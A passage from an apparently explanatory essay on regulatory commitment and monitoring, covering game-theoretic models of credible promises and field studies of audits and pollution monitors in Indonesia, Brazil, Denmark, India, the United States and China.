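Now suppose the firm relies on a newspaper that reports the regulator's choice correctly 99 times in 100. If the firm is certain that the regulator hires inspectors, it will treat a report that none were hired as a misprint and comply anyway. But then the regulator can hire nobody and the firm will still comply, so the firm has no grounds for its certainty. The only equilibrium in *pure strategies*, where neither side randomises, is for the regulator to hire nobody and the firm to break the rules whatever the newspaper reports. Bagwell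 (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight error in observation eliminates the first mover's advantage in this way.

According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a small cost of observing the regulator's choice does the same damage. A firm that already knows what the regulator will do won't buy the newspaper to find out, and the regulator, knowing this, has no reason to hire inspectors.

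Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out random strategies. The example also has an equilibrium in which the regulator hires inspectors 99 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 years, the newspaper would wrongly report "no inspectors" in 99 of the 9,900 years with inspectors, and rightly report it in 99 of the 100 years without them. A report of "no inspectors" is therefore as likely to be false as true, and the firm is indifferent between complying and violating when it reads one. If the firm then complies about 49 per cent of the time, and always complies when the newspaper reports inspectors, the regulator is also indifferent between hiring and not hiring. The regulator gets −1.01, almost as much as if the firm saw everything.

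In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) asked whether players who gradually learn or imitate what works would reach the predicted outcome with the leader's advantage or the one without it. Under most of the learning processes they studied, players could settle on the outcome without the advantage, and in typical cases it was the only long-run outcome. Only one process, in which players continuously switch to their exact best response, always restored the leader's advantage.

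People in a laboratory did better than most of those processes predict. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment in which 120 economics students played a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. A leader who took the committing action earned 4.80 marks if the follower gave way, compared with 3.20 in the equilibrium where the leader has no advantage. Depending on the group, the followers' information was always right, wrong 1 per cent of the time or wrong 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group took the committing action.

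| | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| **No errors** | 15 | 14 |
| **1% errors** | 13 | 19 |
| **10% errors** | 7 | 14 |

In an extra session with 10 per cent errors, nine of eleven leaders took that action in each of the last three rounds. The followers mostly treated the signal as true, and the leaders learned this. Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the group without errors switched actions out of boredom.

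*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives a reason to expect this outside the laboratory. Bagwell's argument holds only if the follower is completely sure what the leader will do before observing anything. A real firm has some doubt about the regulator's budget or priorities, so it pays attention to the evidence. Slightly imperfect observation is therefore probably a minor problem for most rule-setters.

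Some agents can observe only part of what the rule-setter does. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies this problem in security patrols. An attacker might be able to count uniformed guards but not plain-clothes ones. The defender can then commit to the uniformed patrols in advance, but has to choose the hidden ones as if both sides moved at once.

### The temptation to use what the agent reveals

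A rule-setter may find it harder to keep a promise than to make it visible. Soviet planners set harder targets for factories that did well. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) calls this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner that can't commit to how it will revise the rules. The agent's resulting tendency to hold back is called the *ratchet effect*.

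The regulator that buys from a firm with a unit cost of either 2 or 4 faces this problem if the relationship lasts two years. Its best contracts for a single year were 8 units for 24 and 4 units for 16, and a low-cost firm made a profit of 8 from either. Suppose the firm's cost stays the same in the second year, the regulator can commit to only one year at a time, and the firm can quit after the first year.

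If a low-cost firm picks the larger contract, the regulator learns its cost and in the second year offers it 16 for 8 units, which leaves the firm with no profit. If the firm picks the smaller contract, the regulator thinks it is a high-cost firm and in the second year pays it 24 for 6 units, which gives it a profit of 12. Over the two years, the firm earns 8 by being honest and 20 by hiding its cost.

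The regulator could add 12 to the price of the larger contract, making it 36 for 8 units. But a high-cost firm would then take that contract too, earn 4 in the first year, and quit. To get the two kinds of firm to choose different contracts, the regulator has to make the contracts differ by at least 6 units. The best such pair is 9 units for 36 and 3 units for 12. Alternatively, the regulator can offer every firm the same contract in the first year, but it would learn nothing about their costs.

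| Regulator's average net benefit | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding two-year contracts** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **One-year contracts, cost revealed at once** | 13.5 | 25 | 38.5 |
| **One-year contracts, same first contract for all** | 18 | 20 | 38 |

The regulator would do best if it could promise to ignore what it learns. Without that promise, it pays 6.5 in the first year for information worth 5 in the second. It also has to buy a ninth unit from the low-cost firm, even though that unit costs more than it is worth. Freixas and colleagues likewise find that a planner should expect to pay a higher bonus for output than it would in a single period.

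It is even harder to get firms to reveal their costs when those costs can take any value in a range. Suppose each cost level led to a different choice in the first year, so that the regulator learned every firm's cost exactly. A firm that imitated one with slightly higher costs would lose almost nothing in the first year and make a profit in the second, so every firm would want to do this. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove that no first-year scheme makes all firms reveal their costs, and that many different firms make the same choice.

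British electricity companies found in 1995 that a regulator may revise price limits before the agreed date. The regulator, Stephen Littlechild, had announced new limits on their distribution charges in August 1994. Northern Electric then fought off a takeover by promising its shareholders large payments, which suggested that the limits were too generous. Littlechild reopened the decision in March 1995 and tightened the limits. Customers gained, but every company also learned that appearing to have money to spare could lead to tighter limits.

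### Designing what the rule-setter learns

A rule-setter that can't promise to ignore information can arrange not to receive it. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) builds a general theory on this idea. Its designer can commit to this period's mechanism but not to later ones. The agent reports privately to the mechanism, which then produces an outcome and a public message.

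A designer with full commitment can let the message reveal the agent's report, because it can promise not to exploit what it learns. Without that power, the designer may need a vaguer message. Doval and Skreta prove that the message never needs to be more complicated than a belief about the agent, such as "60 per cent likely to have low costs". The agent can then report truthfully, because the designer learns only the belief.

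As with the police announcements about patrols, the designer's possible later beliefs must average to its initial belief. The agent must also be willing to take part and tell the truth, and the designer must want to use each later mechanism, given what it believes by then. A regulator could approximate this by having an outside auditor receive the firm's figures and tell the regulator only which broad category they fall into.

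Doval and Skreta apply the theory to a seller who has two periods to sell one durable object. If the seller names a price and the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the buyer values the object less and cuts the price. A buyer who expects this may wait. Skreta had earlier found that simple prices were best among a narrower range of mechanisms.

With the wider range, the seller can do better by rationing, which means sometimes turning away a buyer who is willing to pay. A failure to sell then no longer proves that the buyer's value is low, so the seller has less reason to cut the price and the buyer has less reason to wait. The seller gives up some immediate sales to make its later price believable.

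These methods recover only part of what full commitment would provide, since a designer with full commitment could also use them. They also work only if an intermediary actually keeps the agent's report from the designer.

### When the agent moves first

An agent can also move first. Leshem and Tabbach (2012) argue in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* that even a lawbreaker can do this, without having to promise anything. Some theorists had dismissed the possibility because nobody can credibly promise to commit a crime. But a company that has spilled oil can't take it back, and the authorities can see the size of the spill before they decide how hard to investigate.

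In the model, the offender chooses the seriousness of the offence, q, between 0 and 1, and the enforcer chooses the chance of detection, p. In the numerical example, an undetected offender gains 2q − q². A detected offender loses that gain and pays a penalty of S × q. The offence does harm worth q, but the harm is repaired if the offence is detected, for instance because the offender has to clean it up. Detection costs the enforcer (0.1 + p)³. The table shows the results for two values of S.

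| S | First mover | Seriousness | Chance of detection | Enforcer's loss | Offender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | Enforcer | 0.44 | 58% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| **0.8** | Offender | 0.49 | 30% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| **2** | Enforcer | 0 | 50% | 0.22 | 0 |
| **2** | Offender | 0.32 | 23% | 0.28 | 0.27 |

With the low penalty, both sides do better if the offender moves first. The offender keeps the offence fairly small so that the enforcer won't look very hard, and the enforcer saves money on detection. Leshem and Tabbach compare this to the tacit truces that police forces are said to keep with organised criminals. With the high penalty, the enforcer should commit first, because it can then deter the offence completely.

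The enforcer can manage even though it moves second, because detecting an offence repairs some of the harm and so gives it a reason to investigate. If detection repaired none of the harm, an enforcer that had not committed in advance to investigating would gain nothing by doing so afterwards, and the offender could do whatever it liked. A government faces much the same problem after a completed coup.

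Leshem and Tabbach suggest that their model may help explain why violence rose in Mexico in the years after President Felipe Calderón launched a campaign against drug traffickers at the end of 2006. In their model, an offender that had held back to avoid attention may stop holding back once the enforcer has committed to pursuing it whatever it does. One country's experience isn't enough to separate this explanation from others, such as gangs fighting over territory the campaign had disrupted.

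Their enforcer can commit only to a single level of effort. An enforcer that could commit to a different response for each level of offence would do at least as well as theirs does in either case, but it would have to make the agent believe a more complicated promise.

### Experiments with extortionate programs

Two experiments tested whether people give in to an opponent that is completely committed to its strategy. Both used the extortionate strategies that Press and Dyson discovered. Against these strategies, a player earns the most by cooperating fully, but the extortionist takes most of the gains.

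Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students in Germany play 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each student earned 30 cents a round if both players cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. A student who defected while the opponent cooperated earned 50 cents, and one who cooperated while the opponent defected earned nothing. The students didn't know that their opponent was a computer program or how many rounds there would be.

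Thirty of them played against an extortionate program and thirty played against a generous one, which also rewarded cooperation but never earned more than its opponent on average. Each program had a strong and a mild version.

| Program | Students | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly extortionate** | 16 | €0.192 |
| **Mildly extortionate** | 14 | €0.208 |
| **Mildly generous** | 14 | €0.235 |
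| **Strongly generous** | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with an extortionate program, compared with 67.7 per cent with a generous one. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated.

Refusing to cooperate cost students money. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. A student who always cooperated could have expected about 19 cents a round, while the program earned 37. The students facing this program averaged about 13.

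Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students might have behaved differently with more time or more information. They recruited another 256 students at Zhejiang University in China and divided them into eight groups of 32. Half of the students played at least 60 rounds and half played at least 500. Half knew that they were playing a fixed computer program, while the others were told only that they had a fixed opponent. For each combination of game length and information, one group faced the strongly extortionate program and another faced the strongly generous one.

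| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told it was a program** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| **Told it was a program** | No clear difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long games where students knew about the program, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263. Mutual cooperation pays 3. Students facing the extortionate program cooperated in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100. In the final 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.127, more than mutual cooperation would have paid. Students who didn't know about the program became less cooperative with the extortionate one over 500 rounds, so extra time alone didn't help it.

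The programs were equally committed in every group, but the groups differed in what the students knew and how long they had to learn. A binding commitment can therefore fail if the other side doesn't recognise it.

The experiments don't show that belief in the commitment caused the difference. Students who were told about the program also had no human opponent to resent, and people may care less about fairness when they deal with a machine. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would respond the same way to a human using a fixed strategy. In a direct test, students would watch another person become bound to the extortionate strategy before play began. The test would also need to let students leave for another partner, as a firm can leave a regulator, because neither experiment allowed this.

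### Ways to make a promise hold

Reputation can support a promise if the rule-setter will need to be believed again. In the earlier licence example, the regulator gets 4 from a clean firm, 1 from a dirty one and 0 if it closes the firm. Suppose that a new firm may arrive each year and that all later firms will run dirty if the regulator ever backs down. Closing a dirty firm costs the regulator 1 now but preserves a gain of 3 in every later year. If p is the chance that another firm will arrive after each one, the regulator carries out its threat when

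1 ≤ 3 × p/(1 − p), so p ≥ 1/4

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that if followers think there is even a small chance that the leader is the kind that always keeps its word, a sufficiently patient leader can get nearly everything that real commitment would give it. This works only if followers can see whether the leader kept its word. A reputation is also worth little to a regulator with one important firm or a minister about to leave office, because neither has much future in which to benefit from it.

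A rule-setter can instead hand the decision to someone who wants to carry out the threat. An official who hated pollution enough to prefer a closed factory to a dirty one would close a dirty factory even without having promised to. Kenneth Rogoff made this argument for central banks in 1985. A government tempted to create surprise inflation can appoint a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, although that banker will also do less to soften a recession.

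Investors seem to believe in this kind of delegation. Mark Spiegel found that the long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices fell after the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. But a government that can appoint an independent official can often dismiss one. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation moves the commitment problem without solving it, because the government must now keep its promise not to interfere.

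Letting the agent leave can also help. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, consider a state that employs every manager and so can raise its demands on those who prove capable. A private sector that competes for good managers makes the state's promises to them credible. In the two-year example, suppose that a firm known to have low costs could earn 8 elsewhere in the second year. The regulator would have to let the firm keep at least that much, so the firm would gain only 4 from hiding its cost, instead of 12. But the option to leave also weakens the regulator's threat to close the firm.

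Under an automatic rule, no one makes the later decision. Leshem and Tabbach mention spending money on detection equipment that the enforcer can't get back. Once a city has paid for a speed camera, it saves little by switching the camera off when drivers behave, whereas it could save a police officer's wages by cancelling a patrol.

A rule written in law is easier to undo. In 1985 the US Congress set yearly limits on the federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts if the government exceeded them. Congress relaxed the limits in 1987, when they became painful, and replaced the system in 1990.

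## Do checks work on parties who can adapt to them?

A rule-setter that inspects as often as it promised may still gain little, because the people it checks can adapt. A firm can behave well on the day of the visit, or move its cheating to something inspectors don't examine. As with cartels, official records alone can't show whether firms are cheating less or hiding it better, so the most useful field studies add a second measurement that the firms couldn't easily influence.

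### Digging up village roads

In 2003, hundreds of Indonesian villages were about to surface dirt roads with government grants of roughly $8,800 each. Each project had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) raised this to 100 per cent for a random selection of the study's 608 villages. The selected villages learned of the change before building began.

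To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. They used local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost to build, then compared that with the village's accounts. Some material always gets lost in building, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much loss to expect without theft.

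In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages with one. Olken estimates the overall effect at about 8 percentage points, although one analysis gives only 4.8, which could be due to chance. Villages that had already had a first audit did no better than those still waiting for theirs, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections.

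The chance of an audit had risen 25-fold, yet missing spending fell by less than a third. Becker's condition for deterrence depends on the chance of punishment, and audits seldom led to punishment. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were problems such as missing receipts and badly kept ledgers, which don't prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. The main threat was that auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

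Officials also seem to have adapted. The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road. The average for all households was 30 per cent. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. But relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which Olken takes as suggestive evidence that favouritism partly replaced theft.

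In some villages, Olken also sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials, which made up most of the cost, didn't fall. Workers had their own pay to protect, whereas each villager lost very little from a missing load of gravel. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' involvement substantially reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but had no effect in villages with one. An official check may therefore replace some of the checking people would otherwise do themselves.

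### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money, so mayors couldn't know whether they would be audited. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. There were 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary of the research by the Brazilian college IDP. Only 292 of these were repeat audits, and the estimate depends heavily on them.

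In Indonesia, the threat of losing an election seemed to make audits more effective. But Avis and colleagues attribute most of the 8 per cent reduction in corruption in Brazil to officials' fear of other consequences, such as prosecution. They inferred this from a model fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the 8 per cent figure.

The main doubt is that corruption was measured by the audits themselves, and nobody dug up the roads afterwards to check. If officials learned from the first audit how to hide theft from the second, some of the apparent improvement would be concealment. The auditors seem fairly trustworthy. Ferrali and Kim report in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that auditors stay for only two weeks, which gives local politicians little time to win them over. Among the bureaucrats who work under the mayors, they found short-run improvement only in management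 practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

### Income that somebody else reports

Tax authorities can check most wages without visiting anyone, because employers report them. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested how much this matters in Denmark. The authorities picked over 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest.

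Kleven and colleagues found that people in Denmark evaded tax on 0.3 per cent of the income that a third party had reported, but on 37 per cent of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so overall evasion was about 2 per cent. On this evidence, evasion was low because most Danes had little opportunity to cheat, not because they were unusually honest.

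The following year, the authorities sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people from both groups. The letters made people report more of their own income, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. This is good evidence for Becker's view that people respond to the odds of detection.

The evidence on third-party reporting is less direct, because the experiment randomly assigned audits and letters but not kinds of income. People who want to evade tax may choose work that lets them report their own earnings. The true rate of evasion may also be above 37 per cent, since an audit can miss unrecorded cash payments. An employer's report is only useful if the employer has no reason to lie. A family firm that pays its workers in cash could agree with them to report less than it pays.

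### When the factory pays its auditor

In the mid-1990s, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 factories, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). To help, the state's High Court in 1996 required each of the more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who would measure its emissions and report them to the regulator.

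*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors paid by the factories they inspected greatly under-reported pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would have cost about 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. When the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same chimneys, the engineers found 59 per cent of factories over the limit for airborne particles, while auditors had reported 7 per cent. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of factories just under the limit, but the engineers found 19 per cent there.

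The researchers and the regulator then changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned up to 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

Auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the change in incentives explains the improvement better than a change in who did the work.

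The factories responded too, reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop relative to the usual variation in the engineers' readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if auditors still took bribes, and rechecks alone might have failed if factories could keep hiring lenient auditors. The experiment also lasted only two years, which gave factories limited time to find ways around the new system.

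### More inspections of the wrong factories

The regulator in Gujarat took part in another experiment in the same years, this time with its own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection for some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, 481 of 960 factories received this treatment. Each was certain of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

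Compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found violations, and the regulator cited the treated factories more than twice as often. But Duflo and colleagues report that it was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, which emit five times the legal limit and which it usually punishes severely. An average inspection in the treated group therefore cost a factory about half as much as a normal inspection.

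When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. Those factories might get ten visits a year, while half of all factories got less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random, though this figure comes from model simulations, not directly from the experiment.

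This result is compatible with the case for random patrols against attackers, because attackers can switch targets, whereas a dirty textile plant can't easily swap places with a cleaner one. But discretion also lets an inspector spare a factory, and the regulator's suspicions weren't very accurate. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better information about pollution would reduce emissions, which fits the results of the experiment with private auditors.

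A later programme in Gujarat changed what factories had to pay for polluting by requiring them to trade permits in an emissions market, rather than simply face a limit. Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than those under the ordinary rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Cleaner air on the scheduled day

Many air monitors in the United States run only one day in six, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. For years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates in advance. If a county's air fails the national standard, its factories face stricter rules and its government may lose federal money for roads, so factory owners and local officials both have a reason to want clean air on monitoring days.

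In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on days when intermittent monitors were on with days when they were off. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution was close to the standard, and was almost zero when its air had recently been good. The gap disappeared when a monitor shut down permanently, and monitors that ran every day showed no such gap.

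If pollution is 7 per cent lower on monitored days, a county can pass when its true average is over the limit. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and the air has 15.7 on unmonitored days and 14.6 on monitored ones. The true average is about 15.5, but the monitor records 14.6, so the county passes.

The satellite Zou used passed over once a day and measured the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe. This makes the size of the gap less certain, but can't easily explain why the air improved every sixth day. It is less clear who was responsible. Local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts, since on monitored days cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less. Gaps were also larger in places with many wood-product factories, which often have spare capacity and so can shift their output more easily.

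The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered a later period, 2014 to 2020. The office, the agency's internal watchdog, found 9 per cent more pollution on off days around monitors that run one day in three, but its result for the one-in-six monitors was inconclusive. Site by site, it found worse air on off days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites and at only 22 of 609 daily ones.

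The office also found about 4 per cent more pollution when monitors that should run daily were off. This doesn't contradict Zou's finding of no gap at daily monitors, because Zou compared days on a fixed calendar, while the Inspector General compared days when a daily monitor was working with days when it wasn't. A local agency might switch a monitor off when it expects bad air, but smoke or extreme heat might also disable one. The pollution estimates came from a model that combined satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so they weren't fully independent of the monitors under review. The office found no proof of deliberate cheating at any particular site.

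Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026) reports that the EPA responded by not publishing the 2025 schedule and agreed to keep later ones off its website. This makes evasion harder for factories, but state and local agencies still need the dates to run the monitors, and their governments also lose if a county fails. Because the cycle is fixed, anyone who learns one date can work out the later ones. Random dates would be safer, but Zou notes that the EPA chose a regular cycle partly because random monitoring is more expensive to administer.

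The Inspector General's other proposal, which the EPA also accepted, was to compare monitor readings regularly with satellite and other data. This would give the agency a record that doesn't depend on whether the local monitor is on. But extra data can also help polluters. E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* describes a Texas polluter that used data supplied by the state to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less.

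### Machines that run all day

An automatic monitor that runs continuously leaves no unmonitored days to exploit, but whoever maintains it can still tamper with it. China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality, and by the mid-2010s it had automatic stations in nearly every city. The cities ran the stations themselves. Some sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into them.

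In 2016 the central government put six private firms in charge of the stations. It chose and paid the firms itself and gave each one cities in several provinces, so that they wouldn't grow close to any one local government. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) shows that cities adapted by buying other goods and services from the firm that ran their stations. The chance that a city had given its monitoring firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5 per cent. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

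After a city signed one of these contracts, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings didn't change. Cities also took less action over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station, and more against those further away, which tended to be smaller and cleaner. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of any improvement the reform had brought in these cities.

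The cities chose when to sign the contracts, so this isn't an experiment. Satellite readings are also less precise than ground readings. A firm may have lowered its readings first, hoping to win a contract, which would still be collusion but would make the timing harder to interpret. The pattern among leaders of different ages is the most persuasive evidence, because an innocent reason for buying from the monitoring firm, such as its skill with sensors, should apply to leaders of any age.

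Paying a checker centrally doesn't make it independent if the party it checks can pay it for something else. A central body paid the checkers in both China's reform and the successful one in Gujarat. But in China, a firm that pleased a city could win more business, while an auditor in Gujarat who pleased a factory risked lower pay if a recheck exposed the false reading.

### Why some checks worked better

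The table compares the cases on four features that might explain their results.

| Case | Could the agent predict the check? | Independent record | Who paid the checker | Likely penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indonesian roads** | Yes | The road itself | Government | Public shame, lost votes | Less money missing |
| **Brazilian municipalities** | No | None | Federal government | Legal action, lost office | Slightly less corruption |
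| **Danish wages** | Yes | Employer's report | No separate checker | Tax owed | Almost no evasion |
| **Gujarat auditors, old system** | Yes | None | The factory | Rare | Widespread false reports |
| **Gujarat auditors, new system** | Visits yes, rechecks no | Engineers' rechecks | Central fund | Fines, closure | Honest reports, less pollution |
| **Gujarat extra inspections** | Partly | None | State regulator | Mainly for extreme polluters | Little change |
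| **US air monitors** | Yes | Satellites, unused at the time | Public agencies | Stricter rules for the county | Cleaner air on monitored days |
| **Chinese air monitors** | Always on | Satellites, less precise | Central government, then also cities | Worse promotion prospects | Lower readings, same air |

Whether a predictable check works depends on whether the evidence lasts. Indonesian villages stole less when they knew for certain that auditors were coming, because a road built with too little gravel still has too little gravel when the auditor arrives. American counties knew the date of every measurement, and pollution fell mainly on those dates, because smoke from the day before would already have blown away. In theory, a rule-setter should use hidden checks when an agent can adjust its behaviour to the moment of inspection. When the evidence lasts, the rule-setter can announce the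 check and still get the full effect of the threat.

An independent record seems to help most, provided the rule-setter uses it. The strongest results were for Danish wages and the reformed audits in Gujarat, where a false report would conflict with a second one. Satellites over the United States and China recorded the gaps for years, but a record doesn't deter anyone if only researchers use it.

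Penalties also matter. Extra inspections in Gujarat found more violations, but mostly ones that carried small penalties. The cases are too few and their settings too different to tell how much each feature contributes. Only Gujarat offers a close comparison, because the same regulator tried two reforms there at once. Making reports more truthful reduced pollution more clearly than adding inspections did.

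### Agents who could stop the check

In all of these studies, the party being checked could not overrule or remove the rule-setter. An Indonesian village head could steal gravel but couldn't abolish the audit agency. A Chinese city could win over its monitoring firm but couldn't cancel the firm's contract with the central government. Factory owners in Gujarat asked the High Court to scrap their audit requirement, but they lost and the audits continued. None of the studies includes an agent that could have ignored or replaced the court.

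A randomized study of checks on agents that can remove the rule-setter is unlikely. To test inspections on an army, a government would have to choose some units at random, send inspectors and punish the violations they found. Only a government that already has considerable control over its army could do this, so the field evidence comes from the cases in which checks have the best chance of working. For agents that can remove the rule-setter, the available evidence is historical, such as the record of coups, and has no randomly chosen comparison group.

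The studies also provide little evidence about agents whose work the checker can't understand. Engineers in Gujarat knew how to measure smoke, and engineers in Indonesia knew how much gravel a road needs. The factories and villages knew more than the checkers about their own conduct, but an expert with the right equipment could have detected any method of cheating available to them.
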